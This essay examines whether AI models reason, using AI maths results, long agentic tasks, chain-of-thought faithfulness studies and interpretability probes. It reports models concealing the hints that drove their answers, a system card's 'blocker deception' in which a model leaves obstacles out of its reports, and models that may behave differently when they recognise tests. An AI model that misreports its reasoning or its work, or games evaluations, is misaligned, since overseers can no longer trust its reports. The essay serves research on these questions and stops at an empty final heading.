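In December 2025, Terence Tao suggested that current AI tools were acquiring "artificial general cleverness" rather than intelligence. By cleverness he meant the ability to solve many kinds of hard problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might include brute force, chance, or tricks similar to ones in the training data. These methods work best when strict checking filters out the failures. He added that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but much less so in AI tools.

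Some of the later results fit this description. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper "horribly written", with often irrelevant citations. Bad writing doesn't show that the search behind the proof was bad, since many human mathematicians also write badly.

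The unit-distance result fits less well. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and that nobody had built software around it to search through proof strategies. A computer also couldn't have found the answer by trying arrangements of points, so any search the model did was among ideas. Even for n = 10^100 points, n^0.014 is only about 25, so the advantage over Erdős's grid appears only in arrangements far too large to construct.

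A second problem about unit distances shows the contrast more directly. It asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four colours aren't enough, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI has since ruled out five colours as well. Its proof shows that if five colours were enough, there would also be a five-colouring of an especially orderly type, and then that no colouring of that type exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, first assumed that OpenAI had run a clever search for a larger network, but the proof has no such network. He describes this as a case where searching had reached its limits and OpenAI found a new approach.

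Defenders of AI reasoning can also question the contrast between search and reasoning. People who prove theorems try many ideas and discard most of them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued in 1976 that both people and machines solve problems by searching, using rules of thumb about where to look to keep the search manageable. So evidence that a model searches isn't enough to show that it doesn't reason.

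The difference seems to lie in how the searcher chooses its next attempt. Mutations arise without regard to what an animal needs, and selection preserves the useful ones. A mathematician whose proof fails because one case is missing will work on that case. If a model's next attempt depends in the same way on what was wrong with the last one, the model is responding to a reason, which is what process rationality requires. An examiner could test for this by replacing the checker's error reports with reports on other failed proofs, while still telling the model which of its attempts had passed. The model would then do worse if it had been using the reports, but just as well as before if it had only been varying its attempts at random and keeping the successes.

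In one example from Alpöge's letter about the Riemann proof, Claude seems more like the mathematician than the mutation. The argument chains together many copies of one operation, each of which imitates a feature of an older proof in a simpler setting. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge thought the purpose of each copy left almost no other choice. This is one collaborator's account of one step, and he works for the company that made the model, but it is the right kind of evidence for calling a system rational.

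### Old methods and checkable fields

Sceptics sometimes reply that AI only recombines what people already know, and there is some truth in this. The tools in the unit-distance proof were standard in another field. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Other mathematicians had studied orderly colourings of the plane before OpenAI's system used them to prove something about all colourings. However, Moshkovitz says that the proof of the unique games conjecture introduces "a completely new bizarre code". Gasarch jokingly suggests that most mathematicians also just combine known ideas and write them up badly.

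The joke is fair, since most human proofs also recombine known methods. Process rationality also doesn't require originality. Someone who solves a problem by seeing that an old method applies has responded to a reason for using that method. Recombination would count against a model only if the model tried combinations without regard to whether they suited the problem.

There may still be a limit to what recombination can do. In his Computational Complexity post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that settling P versus NP will require new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The post appeared less than three weeks before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic version of the question. Fortnow also admitted in the post that in 2022 he thought AI was a long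 way from filling in the details of his own proofs, so he has good reason to be cautious about such predictions.

Skill may also be confined to fields where someone can check the answers. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and developers can use a checker to reward correct proofs during training and to filter them afterwards. Even within mathematics, the successes are uneven. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that mathematicians are examining what makes Erdős's questions unusual to judge how far the successes will spread. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) concluded that if the proofs in OpenAI's October release held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades, but was no closer to settling P versus NP.

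One episode shows why skill at proofs might not carry over to judgement. Mowshowitz says someone asked Claude for the chance that a certain level of effort would prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that it should have considered why anyone was asking, since the proof might already exist. Its confidence was unjustified, and there was no checker to catch it, although an unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, and human forecasters were expecting a solution around 2035.

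### Keeping a goal for days

Besides finding right answers, a practically rational agent has to keep track of its goal, notice obstacles, and change its plan without changing the goal. Most benchmark questions are too short to test this.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof, working largely autonomously for 11 days and writing 13 million lines of Lean. A human proof already existed, so this is weaker evidence of mathematical discovery than the other results, but it is better evidence of persistence because the lemmas were useful only if they eventually fitted together.

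Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (2026), he describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days while one engineer supervised. If even one line in a thousand had been wrong at first, there would have been over 500 mistakes to find and repair, so the work almost certainly involved noticing and correcting errors, not just writing plausible code.

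Translating a program gives a model unusually good guidance, though. The old program shows what the new one should do at every point, and the Rust compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, rejects many kinds of mistakes and reports where they are. The goal also stays the same throughout, and nobody tries to persuade the model to abandon it.

In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods, but it lost money. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also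 told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost.

Claudius's most revealing mistake concerned its discounts for Anthropic's staff. A customer pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to stop the discounts, but was offering them again within days. So it could state the obstacle to making a profit and a sensible response, but it didn't act on that response for long. This resembles weakness of will in humans, though it may have a simpler cause, since Claudius had to rely on written notes for anything that no longer fitted into the text it could process at once.

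Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a second AI agent acting as chief executive made the business mostly profitable. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was forcing Claudius to follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. The chief executive agent was of limited help, as it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in their office and persuaded it to give its stock away.

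These failures could come from a lack of skill or from not using skills that the model had. Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models tasks with simulated blocks, which required the models to gather information, think carefully and carry out a plan. They also tested the skills for each task separately and worked out how well a model would do if it used them fully. In outline, their measure is

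goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score its skills allow − random score).

Suppose acting at random would earn 10 points, a model's skills would allow it to earn 70, and it earns 40. Its goal-directedness is then 30/60, or 0.5. A weaker model that also earns 40, but whose skills allow no more than that, scores 1.

Most of the models scored below 1. Each model's score was fairly similar from task to task, which suggests that it reflects something stable. Prompts that urged models to try harder made only a moderate difference. But a model may do each part of a task well and still have trouble combining the parts, for example because the record of earlier steps becomes long and confusing. Its low score would then suggest a lack of commitment to the goal when the model actually lacked a skill that nobody had tested. Newer models may also do better than those from 2025.

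### Who deserves the credit?

People and tools contributed to all of these successes, in different ways.

| Work | What the model did | What people did | What else checked or guided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance problem | Found the proof | Chose the problems, checked the proof and explained it | Nothing built for proof search |
| Riemann hypothesis | Developed most of the final argument | Alpöge chose the ideas to combine and the setting | Lean |
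| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | Found the proof, wrote the paper and the Lean version | Set the task | Lean |
| Minimum spanning tree | Generated the main ideas | Verified and simplified them | None reported |
| Bun | Translated the code | One engineer supervised | The old program and the compiler |
| Project Vend | Bought, priced and sold | Moved goods and designed the procedures | Records of costs and customers |

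Alpöge's account is the most detailed. He says that he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas from a much simpler problem, and that he found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the discovery begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. So the proof depended on Alpöge's judgment about what to try and on another company's AI, as well as on Claude. This does not show that Claude did no reasoning, since mathematicians also take suggestions from colleagues and use other people's theorems.

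AI can write most of a company's code while people still make many of the decisions. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. That figure measures the number of changes, not the effort behind them, so correcting one word of an instruction would count the same as redesigning half the program.

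There is not always a correct way to divide credit between a model and the person working with it. Suppose a model working alone could complete 20% of a set of projects, an engineer alone could complete 10% in the same time, and together they complete 90%. Removing the model lowers the total by 80 percentage points, and removing the engineer lowers it by 70. These losses add up to 150 points, more than the 90 they achieved together, because each makes the other more useful.

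Changing one part and observing the result is more informative. If the same engineer fails with an older model, the newer model contributed something that the engineer couldn't supply. If the model succeeds equally well when the engineer may only answer yes or no, the engineer wasn't doing much of the thinking. Project Vend's second phase doesn't allow such a comparison, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures together.

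### Models that recognise tests

Controlled tests give less messy evidence than real work, but a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

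A model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, even if it isn't scheming. It might treat an obviously invented situation less seriously, or check its work more carefully because its training rewarded care on questions that look like exams. Either way, the test would be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

Suppose one model always follows its instructions, while another always does so when it recognises a test but only half the time otherwise. If the second model never recognises tests, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten of them, so ten passes are strong evidence for the first model. If it recognises 80% of tests, it has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, chance of passing each one and about a 35% chance of passing all ten. Ten passes then favour the first model by only about 3 to 1. If the second model recognises every test, ten passes favour neither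 model.

Behaviour in ordinary use avoids much of this problem. Claudius's customers were buying things they wanted, and people who use Bun will find its faults whether or not Claude thought the job was a test. But companies' accounts of such work can be as selective as their announcements of solved problems. Friedman and Duede have called for studying behaviour across many settings. The most useful comparison here would be between each test and similar work in ordinary use. If a model checks fares carefully in a simulated booking but carelessly for real travellers, its test score is a poor guide to how it behaves outside tests.

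## The reasons a system gives for its answers

Reasoning models write out an argument before they answer, and the argument is often good. Process rationality requires that the model give its answer because of that argument, so a good argument and a right answer are not enough to establish it.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose a juror hears strong evidence of guilt. He follows all of it and could repeat it accurately, but he votes to convict because he dislikes people from the defendant's part of town. He would have voted the same way on weak evidence. The verdict is correct and he has good reasons for it, but he didn't convict for those reasons.

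According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the basing relation holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the person holds the belief for that reason. Most philosophers think that a justified belief has to be based on a reason in this way, but that this isn't sufficient, since people can also hold beliefs for bad reasons.

Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes four accounts of what makes a reason the basis of a belief. On the causal account, the reason has to cause the belief. On the dispositional account, the believer has to be disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. On the doxastic account, the reason has to seem good to the believer, and on a fourth account, the believer has to be disposed to cite it in the belief's defence. The prejudiced juror seems to meet the last two conditions, because he finds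 the evidence convincing and would cite it. To catch him, an examiner needs one of the first two accounts, either of which could be tested by changing the evidence to see whether the verdict changes.

Even that experiment can mislead, because a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. If gruesome photographs make a juror angry and he convicts out of anger, the evidence caused his verdict, but not because it supported a finding of guilt.

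A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought can have produced the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. They can examine the network's internal computation for signs that the model reached the answer in a different way, but most test faithfulness by changing what the model reads or writes.

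### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the first well-known test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with a cue unrelated to the right answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

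One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the cue, a model explained that this is part of football and answered correctly. When the cue favoured "implausible", the model wrote that the phrase probably came from another sport.

Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more suspicious, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

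Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers over 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. These models resemble the juror, except that their arguments were also bad.

Newer results vary much more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, both without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training and family predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

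These rates determine how much a reader can learn from a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint. If a model mentions a fraction m of the hints it uses, and never reports using a hint it ignored, then an omission is 1 / (1 − m) times as likely when the model ignored the hint as when it used it.

| Model | Mentions hints it used | Likelihood ratio from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 1.3 |
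| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 1.6 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 9.9 |

For the first three models, not mentioning a hint is hardly evidence that the model didn't use it. The figures are rough, because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

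The evidence also depends on whether one reads a model's chain of thought or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that some commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning.

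Following a hint can be rational. A professor's opinion is evidence about a question in the professor's field, and a leaked answer key is even better evidence, though using it may be wrong. So a model may respond to a good reason and then write down a different one. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logical puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may have left out some of the helpful hints because it had worked out the answer itself and had little reason to mention a hint that agreed with it.

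Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them, by asking models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that argues for "yes" both times is probably fitting its arguments to a bias towards that answer. GPT-4o mini showed such a pattern on 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, did so on only 0.04%. In Anthropic's test, the same Claude model had failed to mention three-quarters of the hints it used. The 0.04% figure suggests that Claude rarely contradicted itself in this way without planted hints, but it doesn't show that Claude's reasoning was nearly always faithful, because the paired questions miss any bias that doesn't produce a contradiction.

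### Changing the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the chain of thought but not the question. Suppose a model that is booking a flight writes that flight A costs £90 plus £60 for a suitcase, or £150, while flight B costs £140, so B is cheaper. An examiner changes the suitcase charge in the chain of thought to £20 and the total to £110, then lets the model finish. If the model now books A, its choice depends on the chain of thought.

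If the model still books B, it may have ignored the text, or it may have checked the booking page again and noticed the mistake. Correcting a mistake is rational, so an unchanged answer counts against the model only if the examiner can rule out a correction.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a cruder version of this test to challenge the hint studies. They argue that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it does say, since no short text can list everything that influenced a network. In their hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots. In many settings the model no longer gave the hinted answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting this happened 60% of the time.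 So the removed text had often helped to produce the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint.

They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. "Old text" is the chain of thought it writes without the hint, and "new text" is the one it writes with the hint. Then

direct effect = p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)

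indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text).

Suppose a model gives answer C with probability 10% when it has no hint and the old text. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises this to 35%, a direct effect of 25 percentage points. Supplying the new text without the hint raises it from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the text influenced the answers and did not merely justify ones already settled.

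That isn't enough for process rationality, though. Suppose the juror's prejudice makes him look only for signs of guilt in the evidence, and the case he builds then convinces him. His verdict rests on that case, but his prejudice determined what went into it. The same problem arises when a hint shapes a model's argument and the argument shapes its answer, unless the hint was itself a good reason.

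Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and found that one model, Gemma 3 4B, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 tries. They take this as a sign that single chains of thought are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentions the professor only 13% of the time would also have about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 tries. They reply that mentions of other kinds of hint hardly increased with more tries, but a model that almost never mentions those hints would produce the same result. Also, only 36% of the mentions reported by their detection model were real. The results with the three dots are more reliable, because they held when the researchers kept only texts that contained no words from the hint.

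### Text that helps without its meaning

Maze experiments by Kambhampati's group show how little the content of a chain of thought can matter. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. Some of the models learned from the search records of other mazes. The researchers also wrote a program that checked every step of the search records the models produced.

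| What the model trained on | Mazes solved | Right answers with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no record |
| Paths and correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Valmeekam and colleagues trained the last two models further, rewarding only correct paths, and the models' scores rose to 89.6% and 99.5%. The model with the irrelevant records got the higher score, but it still never wrote a valid record.

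The model trained on correct records wrote sound reasoning beside nearly every right answer, but the last row shows that this doesn't prove the reasoning produced the answers. The model may still have used its records, since two models can solve the same mazes in different ways. Testing this would require changing its record halfway through and seeing whether its path changed. But on the hardest mazes in another experiment, only 51.8% of a similar model's correct paths came with a valid record, so the other 48.2% can't have come from carrying out the search correctly in writing.

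*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests one explanation for how irrelevant text can help, by distinguishing what the tokens do from what they mean in English. The text can carry information from one step to the next without putting it in a form we would recognise, just as a knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy milk without meaning "milk".

In other tasks, the content of a model's written reasoning clearly matters. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested models on problems such as long multiplication. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the models' working hardly changed their accuracy. But when the researchers altered some of the intermediate numbers at random, the later steps and the final answer changed to match, so the numbers were part of why the model gave its answer.

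### Easy problems and hard ones

Unlike most of the questions in the hint studies, long multiplication requires the model to write out steps. A network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before writing something down. If a problem takes more than that, the model has to write intermediate results and use them in later steps. On an easier problem, the model can reach an answer first and then write any steps that lead to it.

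In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic found that writing a chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly simple science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions in its 2025 study weren't hard enough to require written steps, and that a model might have to reveal its real reasoning on harder ones. The low rates from hint studies are therefore weak evidence of how a model solves a problem that it can't solve without writing.

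"Hard" here has to mean hard for the model to do without writing, which isn't the same as hard for people. Anthropic found that its models were less faithful on more difficult questions. This can still fit the distinction, because a graduate-level science question can be difficult when the model doesn't know a fact, and written working won't supply it. A model that is unsure of the answer also has more reason to rely on a hint.

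Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on mathematics without letting it write any steps, it could solve problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. In another test, researchers told models to answer one question while writing about something else, and only Astra succeeded. Examiners therefore can't assume that Astra needed its written steps just because a person would have. To find out, they have to remove the steps and see whether it fails.

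### Right answers with wrong explanations

A model can also be wrong about why its solution works. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had a model repeatedly try to improve a piece of software and explain each change. The two tasks were to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them and to adjust the settings used to train a neural network. He counted an explanation as correct if the measurements changed as it predicted.

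| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting a network's training | 60% | 90% |

In at least 31% of attempts at the first task, the change worked although the explanation was wrong. In one case, the model predicted that its change would help the processor find data in its fast memory more often. The program ran about 1% faster, but the processor failed to find data there about 22.2% of the time, as before. In the second task, the model correctly identified one of its earlier changes as the cause of unstable training, but its fix made the results worse.

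Chacón Sartori's experiments show that, at least in these two tasks, success is poor evidence for the explanation that comes with it. They don't establish his conclusion that the model's actions don't rest on its explanations, because they test whether the explanations are true, not whether they led to the actions. A doctor may base a prescription on a correct diagnosis even if the drug turns out not to work. Similarly, the model may have changed the program because it expected better use of fast memory, even if that expectation was wrong. To test whether the model acted on its explanations, he would have had to change the diagnosis in its text and see whether it chose a different remedy.

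OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a different failure under the heading "Blocker Deception". In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, so the model could often report the obstacle, and leaving it out was more a failure of performance than of competence. The omissions still matter for judging the model's reasons, because a reader who doesn't know that a file was missing can't tell which conclusions are unsupported.

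### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, all of them identical. 40% of people chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

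In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. When they didn't notice, they often defended the choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

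The man's explanation was false, but he may still have had a good reason for his original choice, such as the woman's smile. When a person or a model gives an unfaithful explanation, we learn that the stated reason wasn't the real one, but not what the real one was. If we required accurate self-reports before calling a choice rational, many sensible human choices wouldn't qualify either.

These experiments are a fair comparison for a model that explains its answer afterwards, but not for one that works through a long calculation before answering. The second model is more like a person doing long division on paper, where changing a digit halfway through usually changes the result. People's poor memory for why they chose a pair of stockings is no reason to doubt that they use their written working.

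A faithful account can also report a bad reason. If the juror said openly that he convicted because of where the defendant lives, his account would be faithful, but his verdict would be just as irrational. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a less obvious case in four models that had to judge how far to trust a source. Their trust depended on whether the source described its methods in a convincing style, but hardly at all on whether its statistics were possible. The measure of trust differed by no more than 0.03 between valid and impossible statistics, whether or not the models reasoned in writing first. If a model wrote that it trusted a source with impossible statistics because the methods sounded careful, its account could be accurate, but it would still have ignored a decisive reason not to trust the source.

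## Evidence from inside the system

A model's written reasons may be false, and different processes can produce the same answers. Researchers can avoid both problems by examining the network itself. When a network processes text, each unit takes a numerical value, called an activation, that depends on the input. Anyone with a copy of the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, can record the activations, change some of them and let the computation continue. Neuroscientists can do this only crudely with a living brain.

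Cummins's two multiplying machines show why this helps. To multiply 12 by 24, the machine that adds repeatedly has to compute 12, 24, 36 and so on. The machine that uses the school method has to compute 48 and 240, which it adds to get 288. Someone who could read these intermediate numbers could tell the machines apart even if one of them had artificial delays.

### Reading and changing an Othello board

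In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which change with every move.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random games of Othello, written as lists of squares. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a second model without any games that began with one particular opening move, then tested it on games with that opening. Its first choice was illegal 0.02% of the time, so it wasn't repeating stored games. But it could still have been relying on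 many surface cues about which moves tend to follow which.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. They built it as follows:

1. Run the model on many unfinished games and record its activations at one layer.
2. Label each record with the true state of every square: black, white or empty.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.
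4. Test it on records it has not seen.
5. Repeat all this with an untrained network.

At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network. Even an untrained network preserves traces of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could work out the board from those alone, but the 26.2% error rate shows that this probe could not.

Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, did badly when the labels were black and white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well when the labels are whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which is how the model records the board. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

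A successful probe shows that the network contains some information, but not that the information affects its answers. Even if a brain scan could read the prejudiced juror's memory of the evidence, we wouldn't know whether the evidence led to his verdict. Li and colleagues therefore altered the model's activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, say from white to black. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations that still reflect the original board. Then they compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

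After the alteration, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position; the average would have been 2.68 if the alteration had done nothing. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A model that worked by finding similar games in its training data would have had nothing to match those positions with.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with an analogy. Suppose an animal that has only heard your Othello moves keeps calling out legal ones, and you then find that it has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. The alteration experiment is like moving one seed and hearing the next call change. The experiment's result is good evidence that the model chooses legal moves because of where the discs are, which is process rationality in a very narrow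 task. It isn't evidence that the model plays Othello well, since random games contain no strategy to learn.

### A map that behaviour had hidden

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation, and a third from random walks. On new trips, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

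Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the street map that the third model's routes implied. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also checked whether each model allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The best score, from the third model, was only 0.50 out of 1. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

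All of these tests examined only outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. From its activations they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then changed the position represented in the model by subtracting the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and adding the pattern for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model's next move was the right one from the new position. It never made that move without the edit, and made it in only 8% of trials when they used patterns for random intersections. They also found that the model represents the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

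The model's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as patterns in a small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. When a taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, the signal for its position weakens and the pattern for a different intersection can take over. Such cases made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so the model was more competent than its performance suggested.

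The original conclusion seems right for the other two models. The table combines Beckmann and colleagues' measurements with results from the earlier detour tests, in which the examiners replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones.

| Model trained on | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
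| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 99% | 8% |
| Varied shortest routes | 17.1% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 99% | 100% |

The model that found shortest routes so well had a very poor internal map. Its ordinary routes gave little sign of this, but it scored only 0.10 on the test that compared continuations from the same intersection. A single probe could also have missed the problem, because the one Vafa and colleagues used to identify the current intersection was right 91% of the time even for this model.

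### Two ways to predict an orbit

Another group led by Vafa asked whether a model that predicts planets' positions has learned the law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means an exact match. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, and used software to find a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that

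F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

The "inductive bias probe" used by Vafa and colleagues tests how a model behaves after extra training and doesn't read its activations. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) read the activations of similar models trained on simpler orbits. They varied how many past positions a model could use. When it could use only the last two, a probe of the activations recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. When it could use 100, a probe recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9, but recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse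 at about 0.998. Kepler had described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why they have that shape.

The models with the longer memory made more accurate predictions. A forecaster who fits an ellipse to past positions and continues the curve has a good reason for the forecast, so a model can lack Newton's law without being irrational. Fitting an ellipse would fail if another star passed close by, whereas Newton's law would still apply. However, Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they haven't shown that either kind of model relies on the quantities they found. The 0.9 for force in the "Keplerian" model doesn't show that the model uses force, because force depends on position, which every model received, and a probe can partly recover it even if the model never uses it.

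### Tracing a circuit

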